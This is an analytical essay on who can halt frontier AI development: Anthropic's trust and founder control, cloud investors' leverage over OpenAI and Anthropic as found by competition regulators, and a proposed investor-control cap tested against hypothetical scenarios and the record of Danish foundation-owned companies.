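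At OpenAI in 2023, the chief executive and most of the staff defeated the board although they had no legal power over it. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, a similar alliance at Anthropic would have a legal way to do this. Employees may well be better judges of safety than outside shareholders, and many joined Anthropic because of its mission. But they often own stock, so if the trust delayed a valuable model, the people it most needed to persuade could lose money from the delay.

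### Is the trust powerless?

The blogger who obtained the 2024 charter had already asked whether the trust might be powerless because stockholders could override it on terms that outsiders did not know. The charter answered only part of this question, and two years later loops was still calling on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. A separate voting agreement was also secret, and loops thought it might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

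A smaller worry was that Amazon and Google might be able to enforce the trust agreement. The company can enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. Because this test refers to equity, nonvoting stock might count. But a right to enforce the agreement is only useful if the trustees break it, and it would not let an investor tell them whom to elect.

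The best evidence against the charge that the trust is powerless is that it has elected directors and can remove them without the founders' consent, which gives those directors good reason to listen to it. The founders' 50.1% gives them no say over the trust's four seats, because Class F does not vote on them. If the trustees filled all four with people who wanted a new chief executive, those directors could outvote the other three.

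The trust's weakness is that its power depends entirely on such appointments. According to Popular AI, the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice, but they cannot order a halt. If the trustees wanted a model delayed by six months and management refused, they would have to persuade their directors or, if that failed, find replacements who understood the question and were ready to overrule the founders. Meanwhile, the company could release the model. OpenAI's safety committee is in a better position because it can itself require a halt to a release.

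Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left. He says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the trustees' backgrounds support that description. Besides Bernanke and Stubbs, the trust has Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. All four have relevant experience, but none is known mainly for AI safety research.

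Anthropic can fairly reply that trustees do not need to be researchers. Their main task is to choose directors who will ask hard questions, and a former central banker knows a good deal about institutions that have to resist pressure. National security expertise also matters when models can help people carry out cyberattacks. Still, the trustees have to recognize when management's account of a risk is wrong, and on technical questions they largely depend on the company's staff or outside advisers.

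The charge that the founders are the real controllers is easier to support. They hold the two top executive posts and the majority of the general vote, while one of the seats in the trust's board majority was empty for months. Popular AI accepts that founder control could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that it leaves decisions about Claude's safety and permitted uses to a small group. The founders' defence is that somebody has to hold the votes in a listed company, and people who have pledged to give away most of their wealth are safer than whoever buys the most shares. That is a reasonable argument for keeping control from Amazon, but a much weaker one for letting the founders overrule the trust, which exists partly to check them.

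### The training delay of November 2026

Ten days after the listing closed, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted to use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued.

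Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, though it can still release them to selected users. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

The trustees could not have ordered any of this. They could have advised it, or their directors could have pressed for it on the board, but the chief executive announced it. The trust's right to advance notice might not apply to a limited release either. It covers the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which presumably means giving the model itself to another party, and customers who use Claude over the internet never receive the model.

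The delay counts against one of Mowshowitz's conclusions. A month earlier, he had read the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry agreed to. Anthropic then slowed down alone, at least for six weeks. New shareholders who disliked the decision could not vote it down, and Amazon and Google had no general vote.

The cost was probably modest for a company with so much cash. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year from 30 September 2026, or roughly $8 billion for an average six weeks. Much of the computing this pays for serves customers and keeps earning money while training waits. Anthropic also expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, enough to cover those commitments for about 20 months even without revenue. It could therefore delay a model without first asking an investor for more money, whereas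 1860 Munich lost its licence over €2.7 million.

The safety benefit may have been modest too. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay could still be worthwhile if the company uses the six weeks to fix security problems before training starts. But management chose this delay itself, so it is weak evidence about whether the trust could impose a longer one on founders who opposed it.

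## Microsoft, Amazon and Google: influence through cloud contracts and consent rights

Amazon's and Google's shares give them no vote on Anthropic's directors, and Microsoft cannot appoint any of OpenAI's. But all three companies rent out the computers the two developers use to train and run their models. Any influence they have comes mostly from those contracts and from side agreements that other shareholders rarely see. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and Germany have examined these partnerships, and the American and British authorities have published parts of what they read.

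### How an investment comes back as cloud spending

When a cloud company invests in an AI developer, the developer usually promises to spend much of the money renting that company's computers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, calls this circular spending. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), an FTC staff report, compiles the publicly reported sums.

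| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's reported cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promised with Amazon's second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had thus promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested. Its 2023 contract with Amazon reportedly required it to spend $4 billion over five years, the same amount as Amazon's first investment. Suppose, for illustration, that supplying a dollar's worth of computing costs Amazon 60 cents. Amazon would invest $4 billion, get $4 billion back in fees and spend $2.4 billion providing the service, so its $4 billion stake would cost it $2.4 billion. Anthropic would get computing it needs but have to buy it from Amazon.

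One cloud company said publicly that separate teams had negotiated its investment and the cloud contract, but internal documents suggested to FTC staff that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One company listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that it ran little risk, because it could rent the same machines to someone else or use them itself if the developer ran out of money. In a dispute, a supplier with other customers waiting also has less to lose from ending the partnership than a developer with nowhere else to train its models.

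The sums have since grown much larger. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Cutting Anthropic off would also now do much more damage to Amazon's own accounts, since Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

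### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their partnership agreements and related internal documents. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and FTC staff published their report in January 2025. One commissioner dissented in part when the FTC voted to release the report, and a second joined his statement, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

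To protect trade secrets, the staff removed many names and attributed many of the rights to "at least one" partnership. The report is therefore good evidence that such rights exist, but it often does not identify who holds them.

At least one cloud company's executives had the right to consult with and advise the developer, and at least one company also received advance notice of important decisions. These rights are weaker than consent rights because the developer can go ahead even if the investor objects. But they let the investor give its views before the developer decides, when the developer is easiest to persuade. The FTC's staff found that the companies used such rights to very different degrees.

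One partnership effectively required the developer to offer its models on the investor's cloud on the same terms as on its own service, so it could not release a new model by itself first. This commercial term could get in the way of a cautious release. Suppose a developer wants to give a risky model to a few hundred of its own users and watch what they do with it before offering it more widely. Under a strict parity clause, it might have to launch on the investor's cloud at the same time or persuade the investor to wait. A well-drafted clause would make an exception for safety testing.

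The investors also learned a great deal about the developers. One received weekly revenue trends, and one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft had the people, computers, data and legal rights to continue the work. If a developer stops work on a dangerous model, others with access to the underlying technology may therefore continue.

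Switching cloud suppliers is slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Amazon and Google offer some of their chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that leaves may also have to rewrite software.

The FTC's staff named three things to watch in the partnerships: access to computers and skilled workers, the cost of switching, and the investors' access to sensitive information. They did not try to decide whether the partnerships harmed competition, which would have required evidence from other companies. They also did not examine who could delay a model on safety grounds.

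### Britain's scale from influence to control

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered the narrower legal question of whether any of the partnerships amounted to a merger it could review. British law recognizes three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy without a majority of the votes. The highest is a controlling interest, which normally means holding a majority of the votes.

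An investor with material influence over OpenAI might be able to block or delay a deal to put ChatGPT on another company's phones, while an investor with de facto control could decide which phone makers OpenAI worked with and on what terms. The CMA says there is no "bright line" between the two levels, so it looks at how the companies behave as well as their contracts.

| Partnership | Decision | Level of influence | Why the CMA could not review it |
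|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Left undecided | Anthropic was too small in Britain |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence found | Google had not reached the lowest level |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | High degree of material influence | Microsoft had not moved up to de facto control |

The CMA closed the Amazon case because the partnership did not meet its size thresholds. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million, and the two companies together did not supply a quarter or more of any product in Britain. The decision is poor evidence that Amazon lacked material influence, because the CMA never had to decide that question.

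Amazon had also obtained a right to hear first about any potential change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* describes this right, but the full decision has a blank in the same place. The right would not let Amazon stop a sale, but rival bidders may hesitate to spend months on an offer that Amazon can top. If a long halt left Anthropic short of money and in need of a buyer, Amazon would have an advantage.

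Google had comparable consultation rights, and the CMA did rule on its case. *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) gives several reasons for finding that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seats, and none of the supply or funding agreements required its consent to Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and kept raising money from others. The companies were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters, and their internal documents contained no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google.

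The CMA also pointed out that other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and that their interests might differ from Google's. This is persuasive for most commercial questions, since Amazon and Google each want Claude to run on their own chips and their advice will often conflict. But they may give the same advice on whether to hold back a profitable model for six months.

### Microsoft's consent rights at OpenAI

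The most revealing of the three decisions is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), although much of it is blacked out. Microsoft's formal voting rights were limited to typical protections for a financial investor. Until 2023 it could also appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, but it never did. Microsoft's influence came from being OpenAI's largest investor and exclusive supplier of computing, and from holding an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology.

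Early in the investigation, OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it. In September 2024 it changed its account, describing Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs and giving examples of how Microsoft had used that hold. OpenAI was by then planning a restructuring and renegotiating its supply of computing, so it had a reason to complain. But the CMA also had documents from both companies, and it concluded from them that Microsoft had used its position as largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, and that its control of computing let it put significant pressure on OpenAI.

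Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence since 2019. This admission carried little legal risk, because the deadline for reviewing the 2019 investment had long passed and the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained a higher level of control.

The examples of consent rights in practice are all commercial. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product on OpenAI's publicly sold service instead. OpenAI also discussed a deal with Apple, and Microsoft seems not to have objected. In a third example, from late 2024, the only detail given is that OpenAI decided not to pursue something. So much has been removed from these accounts that a reader cannot tell how often Microsoft refused and how often OpenAI changed its own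 mind.

OpenAI complained that, when it wanted to restructure, Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights, an ordinary investor protection, to gain more influence in return for its agreement. The CMA thought the way Microsoft may have used this right was consistent with a high degree of influence. An investor can therefore trade a veto over a rare event, such as a change of legal form, for something of day-to-day value.

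The CMA opened the case because of Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, and it found that Microsoft played a smaller part in those events than many people assumed. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal and little direct contact with the nonprofit's board afterwards. OpenAI's staff and executives organized the petition. Altman consulted Microsoft about the new board, but Microsoft did not have a decisive role in choosing its members. The CMA called Microsoft an influential actor rather than a driver of events, but accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

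OpenAI's new contracts probably determined the CMA's decision on control. The CMA relied particularly on changes that reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had announced the main ones only six weeks before the decision. OpenAI had also raised $6.6 billion from several outside investors and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks. If Microsoft had kept full exclusivity, the CMA might well have decided differently.

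Germany's Federal Cartel Office (Bundeskartellamt) had reached a similar view of Microsoft in November 2023. In *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, the office assumed that Microsoft had gained material competitive influence over OpenAI by 2021 at the latest, and perhaps as early as 2019. Such influence is enough for a merger under German law, even without control. But OpenAI did no substantial business in Germany until 2023, and the office did not think that year's new investment had deepened the existing link. Microsoft therefore had no duty to notify the office. The office said it would have to look again if Microsoft's influence grew.

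### The contracts since 2025

Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in stages. In January 2025 it accepted a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity, so OpenAI could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft remained the only host for the service through which other businesses build on OpenAI's models until April 2026.

| Term | 2023 agreements | After April 2026 |
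|---|---|---|
| Cloud supply | Microsoft only | Microsoft is the primary partner, but OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud |
| New products | Hosted only on Microsoft's cloud | Launched there first, with an exception if Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them |
| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, with exceptions that included AGI | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| Revenue share | Each company paid the other | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a total cap |

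OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* presents the change as a simplification. But OpenAI also gave up its share of Microsoft's revenue from reselling OpenAI products, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains. A developer can recover a right it once granted, but it may have to give up revenue to do so.

OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, which gives Microsoft an interest in early releases. Quartz (2026) cites a source who put the rate at 20%. At that rate, if a delay cost OpenAI $5 billion in sales, Microsoft would receive $1 billion less. But The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* notes that total payments are capped. If OpenAI would reach the cap before 2030 even with the delay, Microsoft would receive the same total, only later.

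The payments also no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Previously, a finding that OpenAI had achieved AGI could affect what the companies owed each other, which gave both a financial stake in how they described a model's abilities. Removing that link is probably good for safety, because honest assessments of a model matter most when it is very capable.

OpenAI has meanwhile added suppliers. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, describes a cloud deal with Google in summer 2025 and a larger one with Amazon in February 2026. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips. Amazon's cloud also became the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. This exclusivity was narrower than the old one, which OpenAI was getting out of at the time.

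In late 2025 Microsoft also committed $5 billion to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $10 billion. Amazon invested a further $5 billion in 2026 and agreed to put in up to $20 billion more. In April 2026 Google promised up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. If a milestone were tied to revenue, or to how much of Google's computing Anthropic used, delaying a model could also delay the next instalment, even if Google asked for nothing. A developer short of cash would have to count the missing instalment as part of the cost of a halt.

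Nolan reports that a contract protects Anthropic directly by limiting Google to 15% of the company. This cap applies to Google's share of the capital, unlike the 50+1 rule, which applies to votes. If the cap is still in force, Google could buy another $10 billion of stock at the listing price without reaching it, since that would raise its stake from 13.4% to about 14.2%.

### Does a second supplier help?

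Having several suppliers has reduced the leverage any one of them has over an AI developer. In 2023 OpenAI could hardly have continued without Microsoft's computers, but in late 2026 it could keep at least part of its work running elsewhere. A developer that gets half of its computing from one company and a quarter from each of two others still can't quickly replace that half if the other two have no spare capacity. In late 2023 some developers waited months for AI chips.

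The new suppliers are also investors in AI developers. Amazon has money in Anthropic and planned to put more into OpenAI, Microsoft has backed both, and Google owns part of Anthropic while renting computers to OpenAI. A developer that wants to stop relying on one of them will probably have to rely on another. This overlap may help safety a little, because if OpenAI delays a model and its customers go to Anthropic, an investor in both recovers some of its loss and has less reason to object. But if both developers wanted to delay, that investor would lose money on both investments.

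Adding suppliers also adds financial commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts the company's fixed commitments with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Spread evenly, the commitment to Amazon alone comes to more than $10 billion a year, or about $5 billion during a six-month halt. If Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the computers, Amazon has little reason as a supplier to oppose the halt. The pressure against it then comes from Anthropic's own finance department, and adding another supplier on the same terms increases that pressure.

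### Has a supplier ever changed a safety decision?

None of the American, British or German documents describes a cloud investor getting a developer to reverse a decision to delay, restrict or stop a model. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. This claim served OpenAI's interests, but the CMA also saw evidence that the company developed its models independently.

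When Microsoft backed Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023, it affected who held safety authority, because the directors who then lost their seats had the power to stop a model. No particular model was in dispute at the time.

The other episode involved Microsoft's access to an OpenAI model. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India without first getting approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it. Limits on Microsoft's votes would not have prevented the test, because Microsoft already had the model and ran the test without changing any decision by OpenAI.

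The authorities could easily have missed other cases. They were looking for effects on competition, and their evidence ends before the training pauses of 2026. A dispute about a delayed release might still have turned up in their files, because delaying a release is also a commercial decision. The FTC had asked for documents about each investor's influence on launching and discontinuing products. But if its staff found such a dispute, they may have had to leave it out of a public report for confidentiality. Side agreements can also stay hidden for a long time. Google signed the first version of the letter containing its consultation rights in October 2022, and the CMA learned of those rights only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon.

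Some influence leaves no written record. Under the CMA's approach, influence can include a company avoiding a strategy because it expects conflict with an investor. A safety team might want to delay a model by three months but propose three weeks because everyone at the meeting knows the company is about to ask its cloud supplier for more chips. The supplier would never hear of the longer delay, and the minutes would record a unanimous decision.

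## A 50+1 rule for AI developers: draft terms tested against the cases

Microsoft never had a majority of the votes at OpenAI, so a rule that only capped votes would have done little to limit its influence. A control cap for an AI developer would also have to cover contracts, people and money. The six draft terms below do this. The "holding body" is the organization that holds the protected votes, as a parent club does in Germany.

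| Question | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Who holds the protected votes? | A holding body with no claim on profit elects and removes five of the nine directors. No investor can earn an exemption. |
| Which decisions do they cover? | The five directors form a safety committee. Any three of them can delay, restrict or stop training, internal use or release for 90 days at a time. Changing the cap takes two votes of the holding body, 12 months apart. |
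| What may investors have? | Strategic investors cannot vote. Other shareholders, including founders, elect four directors. No investor may hold a consent right over safety decisions or the people who make them. |
| Who belongs to the holding body? | Fifteen members serve a single six-year term. Outside organizations choose ten, and a lottery among willing citizens chooses five. Nobody with financial ties to the developer, its investors or its rivals may serve. |
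| How can members check votes? | Every vote carries a name. The committee writes down its reasons before a decision takes effect, and the holding body can inspect them. |
| What lets it say no? | If the largest supplier left, the developer would still have cash for 12 months and enough computing power for four-fifths of its customers. |

### Six terms and six football failures

Early backers will ask for an exemption. Microsoft has funded OpenAI since 2019 and could argue, as Bayer did in Leverkusen, that it committed before the rule existed. Under a German-style benefactor clause, it would qualify in 2039, after 20 years of funding. The draft has no such clause, because a developer's oldest investors are often its largest suppliers, and a cap that exempted them would achieve little. The developer can reward early risk with cheaper shares instead. The charter should set an end date for any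 existing investor rights that the cap forbids.

Hannover's parent club had every vote in the company that managed its team, but only two of the four seats on the board that could dismiss the manager. A body that elects an AI developer's directors may similarly lack control over whether a model is deployed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy under which the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make that decision. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but do not need the trust's agreement. The draft therefore lets the protected directors order a stop themselves. This power also covers training and internal use, because a model can do damage before its release.

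A power like this can spread to more and more decisions. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that many AI projects raise safety questions, so OpenAI's safety committee could veto a wide range of decisions. The 90-day limit is meant to contain this. The committee can renew a stop any number of times, but it has to give its reasons again each time.

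Hannover's investors also had a contract requiring their consent before the club changed the rules for dismissing the manager. The draft forbids such consent rights but allows ordinary financial ones, such as a veto over new shares that would be paid before the investor's own. Investors could evade this rule through secret side agreements, so they should not be able to enforce an agreement that the holding body has not seen. Eldar and Ørberg propose in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* that nonprofits disclose the presence and influence of outside investors in the companies they control. They found no country that explicitly requires this.

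RB Leipzig's 23 voting members show why an investor must not choose the electorate. The German remedy, open membership, would be dangerous here. If anyone could join the holding body for $50 a year and 5,000 people usually voted, a company could sign up 6,000 friendly members for $300,000, far less than a new model is worth. Football clubs have some protection because most people join out of loyalty to the team. The draft instead relies on outside organizations, such as scientific academies and consumer groups, and on a lottery to choose members. Members serve a single term, so they never need anyone's support for reappointment.

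Because the December 2023 ballot was secret, Hannover's parent club could not tell whether its representative had obeyed its instructions. Named votes solve that problem, but the record can still omit the argument before the vote. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recommends that each decision record cover who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would get a summary without the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object safely.

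Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that a power to stop is unproven until someone has used or tested it. A yearly test would be cheap, since a full day's pause would cost about $22 million for a developer that spends $8 billion a year on computing for training and research.

The last term requires a reserve because 1860 Munich had the votes to refuse its investor but could not pay for its licence without him. The reserve is measured against the loss of the largest supplier because an AI developer can run out of computing power while it still has plenty of cash.

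### A supplier threatens to stop deliveries

A hypothetical AI developer has revenue of $30 billion a year. It spends $20 billion on computing and $14 billion on everything else, so it loses $4 billion a year, and it has $9 billion in cash. Serving customers takes 60% of its computing power, and training and research take the other 40%. One cloud company supplies half of the computing and owns 30% of the shares. Financial investors own 40%, the founders 20% and the employees 10%.

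The safety committee delays a new model for six months. The cloud company had expected to earn fees from the model and threatens to stop deliveries unless the developer releases it.

If the supplier carries out the threat, the developer can halt all research and use its remaining computing power to meet five-sixths of customer demand. The table compares this with an otherwise identical developer that gets 80% of its computing from the same supplier.

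| Over six months | Supplier provides 50% | Supplier provides 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Customers it can still serve | 83% | 33% |
| Revenue | $12.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Other suppliers' bills and other costs | $12 billion | $9 billion |
| Result if it owes the supplier nothing | $0.5 billion gain | $4 billion loss |
| Result if it must keep paying | $4.5 billion loss | $12 billion loss |
| How long $9 billion lasts in the worse case | 12 months | 4.5 months |

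The developer with several suppliers barely meets the draft's reserve term and can refuse. If the other developer refused, it would lose two-thirds of its customers at once, and its cash would help only if someone had spare computers to rent out.

Refusing still harms the developer, which can't train anything while its rivals continue, and a court might take years to decide whether the supplier broke the contract. But the supplier would have turned a delay to one model into a halt to all of them, damaging a company it owns 30% of. If the developer is worth $300 billion and the dispute cuts that by a tenth, the supplier loses $9 billion on its shares. The threat is more believable when other customers are waiting for the same machines.

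### Investors try to amend the charter

A year later, the developer wants $15 billion to expand. Investors offer the money if shareholders get the right to abolish the cap by a two-thirds vote.

Because the supplier's shares carry no votes, the financial investors have 57% of the votes, the founders 29% and the employees 14%. The financial investors and employees together have 71%, more than the two-thirds needed to abolish the cap over the founders' objections. With an 85% threshold, they would need the founders' support. The founders and financial investors together have just under 86%. If the supplier sold its stake to ordinary investors and the shares regained their votes, outside investors would have 70% and could pass the two-thirds vote alone.

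The draft avoids this arithmetic by requiring the holding body's consent. Investors can still pressure its members, who know that the developer needs money, so the draft requires two votes 12 months apart. Investors who want to close a deal this spring cannot wait until next spring for a condition to be approved, and must therefore drop the condition or withdraw the offer.

The waiting period only works if the developer has enough cash to last through it. A developer losing $4 billion a year could last 27 months with $9 billion in cash, but only six months with $2 billion, and then investors would only have to wait for the money to run out. The reserve term should therefore make a developer slow its expansion when its cash falls below the required level, well before it has to accept any offer.

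### Founders side with investors

In the hardest case, the committee stops a training run that the founders and investors both want to continue. If two of the committee's five members change sides, the board opposes the stop six to three. The stop still stands, because it needs the support of only three committee members. If a third member changes sides, the committee can no longer renew the stop, and the holding body has at most 90 days to replace one of the three who switched.

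The founders might also ignore the order. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish institutional control (who may decide on a stop) from technical control (whether anyone can carry it out). A committee without access to the computers depends on the people it is trying to stop. The supply contract could require the cloud company to suspend a training run on the committee's order, even if management objects.

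The draft does not adequately protect the developer if its staff leave. Suppose 2,000 of its 3,000 researchers and engineers threaten to join its largest supplier, as most of OpenAI's employees threatened to join Microsoft in 2023. If they left, the other 1,000 might keep the existing models running, but the supplier would have the people it needed to continue the work. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will drift towards profit for this kind of reason. Their structures restrain shareholders, but employees and other groups with a stake in the company can still apply pressure.

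A committee can improve its chances by explaining its decision, which OpenAI's board barely did. It could also pay researchers partly in cash bonuses that a stop would not reduce. More directly, the supplier could promise not to hire the developer's staff during a stop, but that might break competition law, and it would punish employees for a dispute between their employers.

### Danish foundation-owned companies

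Denmark has long had companies whose controlling owner cannot keep the profit for itself. Foundations control many of them, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Thomsen (2013), in *Industrial Foundations in the Danish Economy*, estimates that foundation-controlled companies make up 5–10% of the economy but account for most of the Danish stock market's value and most corporate research spending.

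Foundation-owned companies last longer than others. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 of them from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other companies. It estimated that the foundation-owned companies had a 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for the rest. Many takeovers, as well as bankruptcies, counted as failures to survive. Part of the gap arises because founders usually hand over a company that has already succeeded. But among companies that had reached the age of 30, only 30% of the foundation-owned ones did not survive to 60, compared with 80% of the others.

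The foundation-owned companies also financed 52% of their assets with shareholders' money rather than debt, compared with 42% elsewhere, which is the sort of cushion the draft's reserve term calls for. The results on investment are less encouraging. On an index of long-term investment, foundation-owned companies scored slightly higher than companies in general, about the same as family firms, and lower than other large companies. The measure is crude, since it records only whether a company reported research spending, not how much.

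Evidence on the profits of foundation-owned companies is mixed. In *The Performance of Danish Foundation-Owned Companies*, Børsting, Kühn and colleagues (2014) used Danish accounts from 2000 to 2012 and found that these companies earned 1.9% on their assets, compared with 3% for others, and that their sales grew by 4.8% a year rather than 6.7%. But their earnings varied less, and the difference in returns disappeared after adjusting for risk. The foundation-owned companies were also about six times as large on average, which makes a simple comparison unreliable.

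*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compares foundation-owned companies with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry. The sample covers 296 listed companies worldwide from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies did at least as well in return on assets and in market value relative to assets. Investors also reacted better to their acquisition announcements, although one might expect managers without a demanding owner to overpay. Because foundations rarely sell, researchers cannot easily compare a company before and after a change of owner. Founders may also choose foundation ownership for companies that suit it. Several Danish foundations, including those behind Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, funded the research.

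These studies make it hard to argue that a company must do badly if its investors cannot control it. They provide much less evidence on whether the controlling owner will give up profit for safety. Eldar and Ørberg distinguish foundations that control a company to earn money for charity from nonprofits that control one to change how it behaves. Nearly all the well-known Danish foundations are the first kind, so they usually want what other shareholders want, unlike a safety committee that halts a profitable model.

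The finances also differ. Thomsen and colleagues warn against forcing companies into foundation ownership because it suits those that can fund much of their growth from their own earnings. AI developers that raise tens of billions of dollars from outsiders are in the opposite position.

### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced a board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk and 28% of the capital, according to Eldar and Ørberg. It used those votes in 2025, when the company was struggling to revive sales of its weight-loss drug Wegovy and had appointed a new chief executive in August. The board wanted to add a few members with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a more extensive change. The board gave way, citing the foundation's voting majority in a statement that Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) published.

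The company announced the change on 21 October. On 14 November, chair Helge Lund and six other directors stepped down, and shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as the new chair (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Sørensen chaired the foundation and had run the company until 2016. Four directors elected by employees kept their seats, as did the chief executive of Novo Holdings, the foundation's investment company.

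An owner with just over a quarter of the capital can therefore replace most of a large company's board in under a month, without a court case and against the board's advice. Still, 24 days is slow for AI safety, since a developer could release a model in that time. This supports giving the safety committee its own power to order a stop, so the holding body does not have to replace the board's members first.

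The episode is weaker evidence about motives. The foundation acted because it was unhappy with how the business was being run, and other shareholders also wanted better sales. The foundation also put its own chair in charge of the company it was supposed to oversee. BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma's Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership* reports that Sørensen told investors the foundation did not want to govern the company this way in future. If an AI developer's foundation did the same, nobody independent would be left to judge the new chair's safety decisions.

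### Objections

Investors may be more careful than the people a cap protects. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money across its holdings in a catastrophe, while a founder may care more about being first. This is a good reason to listen to investors, but not to let them lift a stop. The draft could let any shareholder with 1% of the stock ask the committee to consider a stop and receive a written answer within two weeks. A rival that owned shares might use this right to slow the developer down, but the committee would still decide whether to order a stop.

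A cap can also entrench founders, because the votes that investors lose must go to somebody else. Anthropic's founders gained a great deal of power this way. Eldar and Ørberg argue that nonprofits need independence from investors more than from founders, who often defend the mission. But they limit this argument to founders without a financial stake in the company, and AI founders usually have a very large one. The draft therefore gives founders ordinary votes for four of the nine seats and no say over the other five.

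Fried and Reiter are more worried about the holding body itself. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever enabled the partner to sell the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes. Fried and Reiter see a similar failure in OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman. They expect future companies to let a large majority of shareholders remove such guardians.

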